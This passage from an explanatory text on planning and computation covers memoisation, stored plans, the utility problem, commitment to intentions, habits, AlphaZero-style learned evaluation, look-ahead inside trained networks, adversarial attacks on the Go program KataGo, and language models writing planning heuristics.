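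The researchers fitted a model that works roughly as follows:

1. Score a position by counting useful patterns, such as three pieces in a line with a space for the fourth, and giving each kind a weight.
2. Consider the possible moves from the most promising position, and discard those with low scores.
3. Update the earlier scores, assuming that both players choose their best moves, and continue from the new most promising position.
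4. Occasionally overlook a pattern or stop early.

Van Opheusden and colleagues had 30 people play over five laboratory sessions and also used games from a mobile app with more than a million players. In both sets of data, the model best predicted stronger players' moves when it searched further ahead. Stronger players also overlooked fewer patterns and could reconstruct positions more accurately from memory. These search depths are estimates that depend on the model, but the model also helped predict how long people took to move and where they looked.

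Evidence from chess is less clear. In the 1940s, Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud and found no clear difference between how stronger and weaker players searched. Later researchers disagreed about whether experts mainly search further or recognise more patterns. In some experiments, time pressure or counting backwards harmed experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts depend on search as well as pattern recognition. As Kuperwajs and colleagues note, nobody yet has a detailed model of how people plan in chess.

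Chess players seem to think longer when thinking is more useful. One review describes a study of 12.5 million online games that used a strong chess program to estimate, for each position, how much better a move a player could find by searching further. Players spent more time where the estimated benefit was larger, and stronger players showed this pattern more clearly. We would expect this if players were sensitive to the value of computation, although the program's estimates may differ from what the players themselves could gain.

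People can also simplify planning by looking less far ahead. In one fast-moving task in the same review, participants traced a path through a lattice of discs that scrolled down a screen, and larger discs earned more. Under pressure, they planned fewer steps or updated their plans less often, but were no less precise about the steps they considered. In some models, people search a few steps ahead and then use a habitual estimate of what comes afterwards.

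### Does it explain anything to say that people act "as if" they were optimal?

Calculating the best planning strategy can be much harder than the planning itself. Suppose a map has twelve places, each hiding an amount that can take four possible values, and a click reveals the amount at one place. Each place is either still hidden or shows one of the four values, so there are 5¹², or about 244 million, possible states of knowledge. The ideal strategy has to give the best next click in each of them. With forty places there would be about 9 × 10²⁷ states, and nobody taking part in an experiment does this calculation.

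The psychologists Nick Chater and Mike Oaksford have defended theories of this kind by comparing people to birds. A bird's wing fits the laws of aerodynamics, although the bird has never calculated anything about air. Similarly, evolution or learning might slowly give people a strategy that looks as if they had calculated it.

van Rooij, Wright and colleagues (2014), in *Rational analysis, intractability, and the prospects of ‘as if’-explanations*, reply that this doesn't remove the problem. They distinguish two things that evolution might have done in advance. It might have settled which problem the mind solves, but if that problem is intractable, the mind still can't solve every new case quickly. Or it might have stored the answer to every case. The mind would then only have to look answers up, but people can understand sentences and recognise arrangements of objects that neither they nor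 their ancestors ever met.

This criticism applies well to a theory that says people always find the best plan. It applies less directly to a resource-rational theory, because the best strategy for a limited mind must be one that the mind can run. For example, a person can easily press each of Pollock's buttons once, even if they could never prove that this is the best plan. The theory must still explain how people come to have a good strategy. Evolution and learning are reasonable explanations, since both can take much longer than a single decision.

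Evolution is also limited. Suppose 10³⁰ organisms had each tested a new strategy a thousand times a year for four billion years. They would have tested 4 × 10⁴² strategies, which is fewer than 142 yes-or-no choices can define. Natural selection can build on strategies that partly work, so it doesn't have to test every one. But that helps only if small improvements lead towards a good strategy, and it doesn't guarantee the best one.

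A claim that people are resource-rational therefore needs evidence that they could have learned or inherited the strategy. Callaway and colleagues' results are good evidence that people adapt their planning in one kind of task, but people also departed systematically from the optimal strategy, so we shouldn't assume that they always reach it. Where they don't, the calculated strategy is still a useful standard of comparison, much as omniscience was for Maya's beliefs.

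Van Rooij and colleagues again propose restricting an intractable theory to the conditions that people normally meet. The restricted theory makes a testable prediction that people will start to get answers wrong outside those conditions.

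## When does it pay to reuse a stored plan?

An agent can often save time by reusing the result of earlier thinking. Suppose the courier has to cross a city laid out as a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, from the south-west corner to the north-east. Some streets are slower than others, and he wants the quickest route that goes only north or east. There are about 138 billion such routes. If he added up the time for one route every second, checking them all would take more than 4,000 years.

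But the grid has only 441 junctions. He can start at the destination and work backwards, writing at each junction the shortest time from there to the destination. Suppose the next junction north is 3 minutes away and marked 50, and the next one east is 5 minutes away and marked 46. Going north would take 53 minutes and going east 51, so he writes 51 and draws an arrow pointing east. The whole table takes 840 additions, one for each block of street, and 400 comparisons.

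*Memoisation* means storing the answer to a smaller problem and looking it up the next time. It helps here because many routes pass through the same junctions, and the best way on from a junction doesn't depend on how the courier got there. He can reach the centre of the grid in 184,756 ways, and if he listed every route, he would work out the second half of the journey again for each of those ways.

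Memoisation helps less when few routes lead to the same situation. On a round of forty addresses, the best remaining route depends on which addresses the courier has already visited, so Bellman's table of sub-tours would need about 22 trillion entries. In the maze with thirty turns and one prize, no two routes meet, so storing results doesn't shorten the first search, but it makes the second trivial if the prize hasn't moved.

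Using one large computation many times in this way is called *amortisation*, because it spreads the cost over all the later uses.

### What can an agent store?

In 1972 Richard Fikes, Peter Hart and Nils Nilsson extended STRIPS, the planner for the robot Shakey, so that it could save its plans. The program replaced the particular rooms and boxes in a plan with blanks. A plan to enter the next room and push a certain box back through the door became a plan to enter any adjoining room and push any box there through any of its doors. The result was a *macro-operator*, a sequence of actions that the planner could use, in whole or in part, as if it were a single action.

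In 1985, Richard Korf showed that a small set of macro-operators, or stored sequences of moves, can solve Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. His method solves the cube one piece at a time, in a fixed order. For every place and orientation a piece might be in, a table gives a sequence of turns that moves it into its solved position. The sequence may disturb the pieces already solved, but it restores them by the end.

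If we start with the edge pieces, the first can be in twelve places and either way round, which makes 24 cases. One of these is already correct, so the table needs 23 sequences for that piece. The second piece needs 21, and so on. The whole table has only 238 sequences, because we add the cases for each piece instead of multiplying them, as we would to count the cube's positions. Any position can be solved in 20 turns or fewer, but the table's solutions are usually far longer than necessary.

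Soar, a program that John Laird, Paul Rosenbloom and Allen Newell developed in the 1980s, searches for an answer when its rules don't settle what to do next. It then adds a new rule, called a *chunk*, which gives the same answer whenever the facts used in the search are true again. If the courier reasoned like this and decided to avoid the bridge because of rain and a football match, his new rule would include the rain and the match as conditions, but not the colour of his van.

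An agent can also store an action or an estimate of value for every situation. The arrows on the courier's grid are a policy, because they tell him what to do at each junction. The times are a *value function*, a stored estimate of how good each situation is. If he finds a street closed, an arrow pointing down it is useless, but he can still use the times to compare the other streets, though he has to look one step ahead to do so. Some of the times at earlier junctions will be too low, because they were calculated as if the closed street were open.

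### When does a stored plan pay for itself?

Suppose the courier has much the same customers every Tuesday. He could spend two hours finding a very good round and then drive it every week. This pays if

**number of uses × (chance that it fits × saving when it fits − chance that it is stale × loss when it is stale − cost of looking it up) > cost of making the plan**

A plan is *stale* if it seems to fit but no longer works. If the courier sees immediately that a plan doesn't fit, he loses only the time he spent looking it up.

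Suppose the plan fits on 80% of Tuesdays and then saves him 15 minutes. On another 5% he drives into roadworks and loses 40 minutes. Looking up and checking the plan takes a minute. On average, he gains 0.8 × 15 − 0.05 × 40 − 1 = 9 minutes a week. Making the plan took him 120 minutes, so at that rate he recovers the time on the fourteenth Tuesday.

If his employer has a one-in-ten chance each week of changing the round for good, he can expect to use the plan only about ten times, so he shouldn't spend two hours making it. If roadworks become common enough, the plan will lose him time on average however often he uses it. Suppose it still seems to fit on 85% of Tuesdays but is stale on 25% of all Tuesdays, so that it works on only 60%. His average saving is then 0.6 × 15 − 0.25 × 40 − 1 = −2 minutes a week.

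Often the agent has to make the plan anyway and only needs to decide whether to keep it. The effort of making the plan then doesn't affect the decision. Keeping it is worthwhile if the average saving from reusing it exceeds the effort of looking it up plus the occasional loss. *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (Minton, Carbonell and colleagues, 1987) states a similar condition for the rules that a planner learns from experience: the total benefit of using them must outweigh the total effort of testing whether they apply.

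### How can learning make a planner slower?

Each stored plan adds an option for the planner to consider at every step. Suppose a planner has four possible actions and its goal is ten steps away. It may have to try 4¹⁰, or about a million, sequences. If we also give it four macro-operators, and some sequence of five of them reaches the goal, it has eight options at each step and needs to try at most 8⁵ = 32,768 sequences of five.

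If the planner stores twelve macro-operators instead of four, it has sixteen options at each step. Even if they shorten the solution from ten steps to five, the planner gains nothing, because 16⁵ equals 4¹⁰. If none of the twelve helps with the current problem, it may have to try 16¹⁰ sequences, about a million times as many as it would without macro-operators.

A planner can also learn *control rules*, which tell it which options to ignore or try first. Macro-operators reduce the number of steps to search, while control rules reduce the number of options at each step (Zito-Wolf 1991, *Book Review*). If control rules correctly eliminate two of the four actions every time, only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences are left. But the planner has to test the rules at every step. Suppose testing a rule takes one millisecond and the rule saves 50 milliseconds when it applies. A rule that applies 10% of the time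 saves 4 milliseconds on average, but one that applies 1% of the time wastes half a millisecond. A thousand such rules waste half a second at every step.

Steven Minton called this the *utility problem* after noticing in the 1980s that his planner, PRODIGY, could become slower as it learned. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* distinguishes two causes: a planner may have too many rules, or a single rule may take a lot of computation to test. For example, if a rule applies when any three of the courier's forty parcels meet some condition together, a simple test has to check 9,880 groups of three.

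Minton solved this by measuring how much time each rule saved and how much it used, then discarding the rules that used more time than they saved. PRODIGY kept only about a fifth of its rules. According to Zito-Wolf, it then solved problems two to three times as fast as without learning, in tests on stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms and scheduling jobs. This was close to its speed with handwritten rules.

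Zito-Wolf expected a larger benefit from the learned rules, because cutting the options at each step should help exponentially more as problems get larger. The results did not clearly show this. Minton replied that the planner without learned rules often ran out of time on the larger problems. Nobody knows how long those runs would have taken, so the comparison probably understates how much the rules helped.

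Most of the useful rules that the planner PRODIGY learned came from its failures. Oren Etzioni argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* (1990) that its success depended on finding explanations that don't repeat the same reasoning. For example, if PRODIGY can't lift a block because another block is on top, the explanation is equally short for a tower of any height. But an explanation of how it built a tower of five blocks goes through the blocks one at a time, so the resulting rule may only work for towers of five.

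### Is it easier to adapt an old plan than to make a new one?

If no stored plan fits exactly, the courier might change one that nearly does. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, proved that changing a plan is no easier in the worst case than making a new one, even if the new goal differs from the old one by a single fact.

Adapting a plan can be as hard as making one from scratch, even when we add only one fact to its goal. Suppose a fast method could always make this kind of change. We could start with the empty plan, which achieves a goal that requires nothing, adapt it to the first fact, adapt the result to the first two facts, and so on. A goal of forty facts would take forty adaptations. If there is no plan at some stage, there is none for the whole goal either. So a fast way to adapt plans would also be a fast way to make them, and planning is PSPACE-complete.

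Adapting a plan can even be harder than making a new one if we insist on keeping as much of the old plan as possible. Nebel and Koehler found problems where making a new plan takes only polynomial time, but deciding whether we can keep a given number of the old steps is NP-complete. To keep the most steps, we have to find the best of many plans instead of accepting any plan that works. This may be worth the trouble if the courier has already promised his customers delivery times, but not if he only wants to save himself some thinking.

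He also has to find a suitable old plan. Last month's round for eight customers might suit eight new ones if he matches each old customer with the right new one, but there are 40,320 ways to match them, and vastly more with forty customers. Nebel and Koehler proved that finding the best match is NP-hard, even for some simple puzzles about towers of blocks. A planner can easily find some plan for those puzzles from scratch, so it could spend longer looking for an old plan than making a new one. Several of the experiments that had made plan reuse look good left out this search time, because the researchers had chosen the old plans by hand.

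These are worst cases, and people reuse plans because they expect similar problems to have similar solutions. De Haan, Roubickova and Szeider looked for conditions that make this expectation useful in *Parameterized Complexity Results for Plan Reuse* (2013). In their basic version, the planner keeps the old plan whole and adds steps before and after it. The steps added before it must lead to the state where the old plan started.

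Reusing a stored plan can be hard even if the planner only has to add a few steps. The delivery problem with forty parcels had 4,920 possible actions, so there are about 2.9 × 10¹⁸ sequences of five actions. De Haan and colleagues proved that plan reuse with a limit on added steps is W[2]-complete, so it is probably not fixed-parameter tractable.

Adapting a stored plan is fixed-parameter tractable if the added steps can use only a few *different* actions, even if the planner may repeat them any number of times. An action always sets the same facts to the same values, so the state after any sequence depends only on which actions took effect and the order in which each last did so. Five different actions have at most 326 such orders, so the planner has at most 326 states to search, however many facts describe the world. The courier can therefore adapt last week's round quickly if, for example,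 he only needs to change a few drops at one end.

Nebel and Koehler mention that reuse clearly works in manufacturing, where similar designs imply similar plans. Manufacturers often make the plan for a new product by changing the plan for a similar one.

### Can one plan cover every situation?

A universal plan covers every situation, so a courier who had one would never have to adapt a plan. In 1987 Marcel Schoppers proposed giving such plans to robots in unpredictable surroundings. If a child knocks over the tower a robot is building, the robot looks at where the blocks are now and takes the action its plan gives for that arrangement.

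Matthew Ginsberg objected in 1989 that universal plans would nearly always be too large. Suppose twenty yes-or-no facts describe the situation and the robot has two possible actions. There are 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, possible situations, and a universal plan assigns an action to each, so there are 2¹⁰⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ universal plans. Descriptions 1,000 bits long can distinguish at most 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of them. Almost all universal plans therefore need descriptions about a million bits long, and every additional fact doubles the length.

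Schoppers replied that useful plans, unlike arbitrary tables, can test a few relevant facts and ignore the rest, and that a designer can treat them as a store of results worked out in advance. He was right that we can learn little about any particular task from Ginsberg's count. For example, the one-line plan "Put every block on the table, then build the tower from the bottom up" is close to a universal plan for towers of any height.

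However, some tasks have no such shortcut. Peter Jonsson, Patrik Haslum and Christer Bäckström proved in 2000 that universal plans cannot in general be both polynomial in size and quick to consult, unless a widely believed conjecture stronger than P ≠ NP is false. A complete table is quick to consult but enormous, while a program that makes a new plan at every step is small but slow.

### Why stick to a plan?

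A stored plan saves little thinking if the agent keeps reconsidering it. The philosopher Michael Bratman argued in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) that this is why people have intentions as well as beliefs and desires. If Maya intends to be at a meeting at one o'clock, she can stop weighing other uses of that hour. She only has to work out how to get there, and she can make further plans assuming she will be there.

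A limited agent's plans should be incomplete. For example, a person can decide in the morning to buy a book on the way home but wait to decide how to pay for it, because she doesn't yet know how much cash she will have.

Bratman, Israel and Pollack, in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this idea into a design for an agent with limited computing power:

1. One process looks for ways to fill the gaps in the agent's existing plans.
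2. Another suggests new options when the world changes.
3. A filter rejects options that conflict with the existing plans.
4. An override lets some of the rejected options through if they meet conditions set in advance, such as offering a very large saving.
5. The agent weighs up the remaining options and adds its choice to its plans.

A filter that rejects options conflicting with existing plans saves time only if it takes much less computation than weighing up the options. It could just check whether two activities overlap in time. Such a filter will sometimes reject an option that would have been fine, or let through one that conflicts with a plan.

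Bratman and colleagues illustrate the override with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. She brings a new tube to replace the one in a faulty display, but discovers that somebody has turned the contrast down. She should clearly reconsider her plan. Suppose instead she finds that she could repair the old tube, and after long thought concludes that this would be slightly better. The gain is too small to justify the deliberation, so she would have done better to ignore the possibility of a repair, replace the tube and go on to her next job.

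No override could make Rosie reconsider every time it is worthwhile and never otherwise. That would require working out beforehand what she would decide, and then she wouldn't need to think about it. If we set the override to catch more good opportunities, she will also waste more time on bad ones.

How firmly an agent should stick to its plans depends partly on how fast the world changes. Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this in Tileworld, a simulated grid where an agent earns points by filling holes that appear and disappear. A bold agent finished its current plan before considering another, while a cautious one reconsidered after every step. When planning took time, bold agents did better in slowly changing worlds, where cautious ones wasted time reconsidering plans that were still good. Cautious agents did better when the world changed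 quickly, because they noticed when a hole had disappeared.

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a more complicated Tileworld, where agents also had to buy fuel and got more points for tiles of the right shape. She compared fourteen degrees of commitment at eleven rates of change, with 51 runs of each combination. In slow worlds, the most committed agent did only slightly better than the least committed one. Its advantage first grew as the world sped up, then shrank, but never became a disadvantage.

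Pollack's explanation is that an agent in a slow world has time to reconsider and few new options to think about. As the world speeds up, the agent loses more by stopping to reconsider. In a very fast world, it completes so few tasks that missing a good one is also a serious loss. At the fastest rate, both agents did badly and the difference between them was no longer statistically significant.

In both studies, commitment can help the agent, but the results differ on whether it eventually becomes harmful. The studies used different worlds and different filters, so there is probably no general rate of change at which an agent should start reconsidering. In terms of the break-even condition, faster change makes plans outdated sooner, but it may also increase what the agent saves by not thinking.

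### Do people and animals reuse plans?

In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. For positions from real games, a master placed about sixteen pieces correctly and a beginner about four. When the pieces were placed at random, the master did no better than the beginner. Chase and Simon concluded that experts remember familiar groups of pieces as single *chunks*. Later experiments found that masters have a small advantage even with random positions, perhaps because a few familiar groups occur by chance.

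Chase and Simon suggested that a familiar pattern also reminds an expert of a good move, which would make chunks a store of plans. The memory test doesn't show this, because a player could recognise a pattern and still have to work out what to do.

Experiments with rats test more directly whether an animal is acting on a stored result. In an experiment Christopher Adams published in 1982, rats learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. He then made the pellets unattractive by pairing them with a drug that made the rats ill. Finally, he let the rats press the lever again but gave them no pellets, so they couldn't learn anything new about what it did. Rats that had earned 100 pellets in training now pressed less. Rats that had earned 500 kept pressing about as much as rats that had never been made ill.

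The usual explanation is that rats with less training still consider what pressing the lever will get them, while rats with more training have a habit, a stored tendency to press that ignores what the pellets are now worth. It has been hard to show that longer training also makes people act out of habit. Sanne de Wit and colleagues reported in 2018 that five experiments had failed to show this.

Psychologists call a choice *model-based* when the person works out where each option leads, and *model-free* when she relies on how well the options turned out before. In 2011 Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced a task to tell the two apart. A participant chooses between two pictures, A and B. A leads to a red room 70% of the time and to a blue room otherwise, and B does the reverse. In the room, she makes another choice and may win money.

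Suppose she chooses A, happens to end up in the blue room and wins. If she just repeats what worked, she will choose A again. But if she uses her knowledge of where the pictures lead, she will choose B, because B is more likely to take her back to the blue room. Daw and colleagues found that people's choices were a mixture of these two strategies.

As Kuperwajs and colleagues explain, later researchers questioned this interpretation because a clever enough model-free learner can produce choices that look planned, and someone who plans with a wrong idea of how the task works can seem to be acting from habit. In 2020 Carolina Feher da Silva and Todd Hare gave participants better instructions, and their choices then looked almost entirely model-based. Wouter Kool, Fiery Cushman and Samuel Gershman showed in 2016 that planning earns hardly any extra money in the original task. So even if people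 do rely on past results there, it may be because planning isn't worth the effort.

People may also store something between a habit and a full model. In the *successor representation*, an agent stores which situations tend to follow from each choice, but not how good they are. It can work out new values without going through every step again when the reward in some room changes, but its stored predictions are wrong if the doors between the rooms change. Ida Momennejad and colleagues reported in 2017 that people adjusted better to changed rewards than to changed connections, as expected if they partly relied on such predictions.

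There is also evidence that people store whole sequences of actions. In 2015 Quentin Huys and colleagues analysed how people planned in the six-box maze from their earlier work on pruning. Participants split long routes into shorter pieces, which greatly reduced the number of routes they had to consider. For these pieces, they came to favour particular sequences of moves that differed from person to person, as we would expect if each person kept reusing the solutions they happened to find first. But this evidence is indirect, because the researchers inferred the reuse from a model of people's choices.

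An agent can work out a stored plan before it faces a choice. Kuperwajs and colleagues describe brain recordings which suggest that people also simulate possible actions just after a reward, or while resting between tasks. If so, they do some of their planning when they have more time.

### Beliefs that outlive their reasons

In January, the courier worked out that the bridge was slow in the mornings because of roadworks. The roadworks ended in March, but he still believes the bridge is slow and takes the tunnel, because he has forgotten that the roadworks were the reason.

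Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI and human reasoning, argued in his 2007 essay *Cached Thoughts* that the brain must look up many of its answers. Brain cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, so a person who answers a question in one second can't have gone through a very long chain of steps. He worried mostly about answers that people pick up from others and never check, which feel just like conclusions they have reached themselves.

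His argument from the speed of brain cells makes it plausible that people store many conclusions, but it doesn't show how often those conclusions are wrong. A stored belief can be worth having for the same reasons as a stored plan. For example, remembering 7 × 8 saves working it out every time, and the answer never changes.

But an experiment published in 1975 by Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard shows that people can keep believing a conclusion after losing their reasons for it. Participants tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and the researchers gave them scores that had been decided in advance. Even after learning this, participants who had received high scores still rated their own ability at the task higher than those who had received low scores did.

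One solution is to store the reasons too. In 1979 Jon Doyle described a *truth maintenance system*, a program that records which beliefs each conclusion depends on. When it removes a belief, it also removes every conclusion left without support. If the courier had such a record, he would drop his belief about the bridge as soon as he heard that the roadworks had ended.

The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that people can't keep track of their reasons for everything they believe, because doing so would clutter their minds. It would also be wasteful for beliefs that are unlikely to change. But the courier could easily keep the reason for a belief that he expects to become outdated. If he had remembered "avoid the bridge until the roadworks end", he would have known when to check it.

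## How do machines outplay people without searching every possibility?

Programs outplay people at chess and Go by combining a modest amount of search with judgements stored from millions of earlier games. These judgements determine which tiny fraction of the possible futures the program examines.

Earlier programs relied mostly on speed. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, using special chips and a scoring formula that its designers had tuned by hand. If each player always has thirty options, a machine that examines 200 million positions a second needs nearly two minutes to go through every sequence of seven moves, counting each player's moves separately. Deep Blue looked further ahead by skipping sequences it could already rule out.

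| Program | Year | Chess positions examined per second |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | 1997 | 100–200 million |
| Stockfish | 2017 | 70 million |
| AlphaZero | 2017 | 80,000 |

The figures for 2017 come from *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), in which the company DeepMind introduced AlphaZero. In 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, AlphaZero won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that Stockfish had too little memory and an unsuitable time limit. DeepMind then ran a 1,000-game match under fairer conditions, in which AlphaZero won 155 games and lost 6.

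AlphaZero examined far fewer positions than Stockfish but won by evaluating each one much more thoroughly. Its *neural network*, a large formula with millions of adjustable numbers, needs over a billion multiplications to evaluate one position. At 80,000 positions a second, that is about 10¹⁴ multiplications a second, probably far more arithmetic than Stockfish did.

### How AlphaZero chooses a move

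As *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) explains, the network takes the current position and produces two things. One is a policy, in the form of a probability for each possible move. The other is a value, which estimates how the game will end, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. AlphaZero uses both to build a tree of possible continuations:

1. Start from the current position and follow the move with the highest score, then do the same from the next position, until you reach one that is not yet in the tree.
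2. Ask the network for the policy and value of that new position, and add it to the tree.
3. Go back along the path and update the average value of each move on it. What is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign changes at every step.
4. Repeat this hundreds or thousands of times, then play the move that the search tried most often.

The score in step 1 is

**average value so far + c × policy probability × √(total tries) / (1 + tries of this move)**

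where c is a constant that controls how adventurous the search is. Suppose c is 1, and the search has tried three moves 16 times in total.

| Move | Policy probability | Tries | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 10 | 0.10 | 0.10 + 0.6 × 4/11 = 0.32 |
| B | 30% | 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 + 0.3 × 4/6 = 0.40 |
| C | 10% | 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 + 0.1 × 4/2 = 0.20 |

The search tries B next because B has done better so far, even though the policy ranked A higher. C will eventually get another try, because its score rises while the search tries the others.

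In training, AlphaZero repeated this 800 times for each move. A search that treated all thirty options alike would have to examine 900 positions to cover one move by each player. If the policy narrows the choice to three sensible moves each time, 3⁶ = 729 positions are enough to cover three moves by each player. The search can stop there instead of continuing to checkmate, because the value estimates how the game will end.

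### How training stores what the search finds

AlphaZero's network starts with random numbers, so its first judgements are worthless. It improves by playing against itself. Suppose that in some position the search tries A 200 times, B 560 times and C 40 times. Training then moves the network's policy for this position towards 25% for A, 70% for B and 5% for C. After the game, training also moves the network's value for the position towards the actual result.

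After training, the network can immediately predict what took 800 steps of search to find. The next search starts from these better predictions, so it finds better moves, and training stores those in the network too. AlphaZero also adds some randomness to its choices, because otherwise it might never try a good move that its policy had rated poorly.

The network uses the same adjustable numbers for every position, whereas the courier's table has a separate entry for each junction. Training on one game therefore also changes how the network evaluates similar positions that it has never encountered, so the method can work in games with far too many positions to list. DeepMind used it for chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess with about 10⁷¹ positions. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook, calls it surprising that one design could master all three, because the best earlier programs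 for chess and shogi had relied on game-specific knowledge.

The stored judgements are strong even without search. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program on which DeepMind based AlphaZero, had a rating of 3,055 when it didn't search and just played the move its policy ranked highest. That made it nearly as strong as AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program rated 3,144 that had beaten the European champion, a professional. With search, AlphaGo Zero's rating was 5,185. The gap of 2,130 points means that the version without search should score only about one point in 200,000 games against the version with it.

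### How much search can training replace?

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) trained many AlphaZero-style programs on Hex, a game in which two players try to connect opposite sides of a board. He found that ten times as much training let a program play equally well with about one-fifteenth of the search.

Suppose a program has trained for 1,000 hours and searches for 15 seconds before each move. If it trained for 10,000 hours on the same computer, it could play as well with one second per move. The extra 9,000 hours are 32.4 million seconds, and the program saves 14 seconds per move, so the time saved exceeds the extra training time after about 2.3 million moves. The break-even condition is the same as for a stored plan, with a network in place of the plan.

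Jones had expected search to take much less computing power than training, because a search has to find a good move in only one position, while training has to improve the network's play in every position it might meet. The two turned out to trade off more evenly than he expected, though this result applies only to Hex on small boards. In 2024 Charlie Snell and colleagues found a similar trade-off in *language models*, networks trained to predict text. On fairly easy mathematics problems, a model given more time to work on each one could beat a model fourteen times its size. On the hardest problems, extra training was the better use of computing power.

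Ruoss and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tried to play chess without any search. They had Stockfish evaluate every legal move in every position from ten million online games, spending a twentieth of a second on each move. This produced about 15 billion evaluations, which would have taken one processor 24 years. They trained a network to predict these evaluations from the position alone. To play, the network chose the move with the highest predicted evaluation.

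The network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is about grandmaster level. Its rating was nearly 600 points lower against other programs. Because it judged each position separately, it could also fail to finish games that it was winning easily. When several moves all looked certain to win, it might switch plans from one move to the next, so the researchers let Stockfish choose among the moves in such cases.

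Later networks need less computation for the same strength. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024) describes one that matched the network of Ruoss and colleagues with about a thirtieth of the computation per move. The network can also recognise a *fortress*, a position that the weaker side can hold forever. Ordinary search is bad at this because the stronger side still seems to be winning at any search depth.

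These networks play without searching, but they learned from the results of other programs' searches. Today's strongest chess programs still combine search with neural networks. Ruoss and colleagues note that Stockfish now evaluates positions with a small, fast network.

### Do trained networks look ahead internally?

A network that chooses a move in one pass might still work out a few moves ahead within its calculations. In 2024 Erik Jenner and colleagues looked for this in the network of Leela Chess Zero, a program modelled on AlphaZero. They used puzzles whose solution was a move, a forced reply and a second move. When they altered the part of the network's calculations that represented the second move's square, the network often got the first move wrong. Altering the parts for most other squares did much less harm. They could also predict the second move from the network's internal numbers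 92% of the time.

Diogo Cruz reported in 2025 that the same network sometimes uses information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line. How far it looks ahead depends a lot on the position. The study used puzzles selected to require looking ahead, so we can't infer from the results how often the network does it in ordinary games. The network also does the same amount of arithmetic for every position, however difficult.

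The evidence is more detailed for Sokoban, a puzzle where a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The player can't pull, so a box pushed into a corner stays there. In 2025, Thomas Bush and colleagues studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error, without any planning method built in. They could read each box's upcoming route from the network's internal numbers, and could change the route by changing those numbers. The plan grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network dropped parts that turned out not to work.

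This network solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before its first move. In 2024, Mohammad Taufeeque and colleagues had noticed that a similar network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level. It circled less when they gave it time to compute before moving. It had apparently learned to keep moving while it computed what to do, even though each step carried a small penalty.

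Language models produce text one piece at a time, but they sometimes plan ahead. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic asked a model to finish a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The word "rabbit" was active inside the model before it wrote the second line, which ended with that word. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". In a later study of smaller models, Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen found that the ability to plan grew with model size, but that even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

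So some trained networks plan, in the sense that they represent future steps and use them to choose the current one. The evidence covers planning a few steps ahead in language and chess, and whole routes in small Sokoban puzzles.

### How stored skill fails in unfamiliar positions

KataGo is a Go program trained much like AlphaZero, and it is far stronger than any human. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat it. Their program lost to human amateurs but won more than 97% of its games against KataGo.

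In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them completely. The attacking program lets KataGo form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones, then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo behaves as if the ring were safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, learned this method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without help from a computer.

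These large rings hardly ever occur in games between strong players or in KataGo's games against itself, so KataGo had little exposure to them in training. Its stored judgement seemed to apply but was wrong. Search can fail to correct such mistakes because KataGo uses the same network to choose which moves to examine and to evaluate the resulting positions. Deeper searches made the attack less successful, but it still won most games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

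In 2024 Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on examples of the attack, a version trained against a series of new attackers, and a program with a different kind of network. All three resisted the original attack better, but new attackers trained against them won 91%, 81% and 78% of their games, respectively. Some of the new attacks were variations on the original ring.

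The defences made weaknesses harder to find but didn't remove them all. A person who had once lost a large ring of stones would probably be careful about every later one, whereas KataGo needed a great many examples and still made similar mistakes. Such weaknesses matter most when an opponent is looking for them. The courier has no such opponent, because his customers don't choose their addresses to confuse him.

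### Can language models plan?

In early 2025, language models were bad at solving the standard problems researchers use to compare planning programs. *An Extensive Evaluation of PDDL Capabilities in off-the-shelf LLMs* (2025) tested twenty models and recommended using ordinary planners instead.

A model that can't reliably produce a plan may still be able to describe what makes a situation promising. In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) therefore asked models to write heuristics for a planner. For each of eight kinds of problem, a model received a description of the actions and two example tasks, and wrote 25 small programs that estimate the distance to the goal. The researchers kept the program that solved the most practice tasks, then tested it on 90 new and generally much larger ones.

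For towers of blocks, the best program calculated its estimate by adding one for each misplaced block and two for every block on top of it. The planner still did the searching, so a bad estimate could waste time but not lead to an invalid plan.

| Heuristic | Planner | Tasks solved out of 720 |
|---|---|---|
| FF's simplified plans | simple Python planner | 243 |
| Written by the model DeepSeek R1 | simple Python planner | 373 |
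| Best traditional heuristic | optimised C++ planner | 324 |
| Best earlier method for learning heuristics | optimised C++ planner | 371 |

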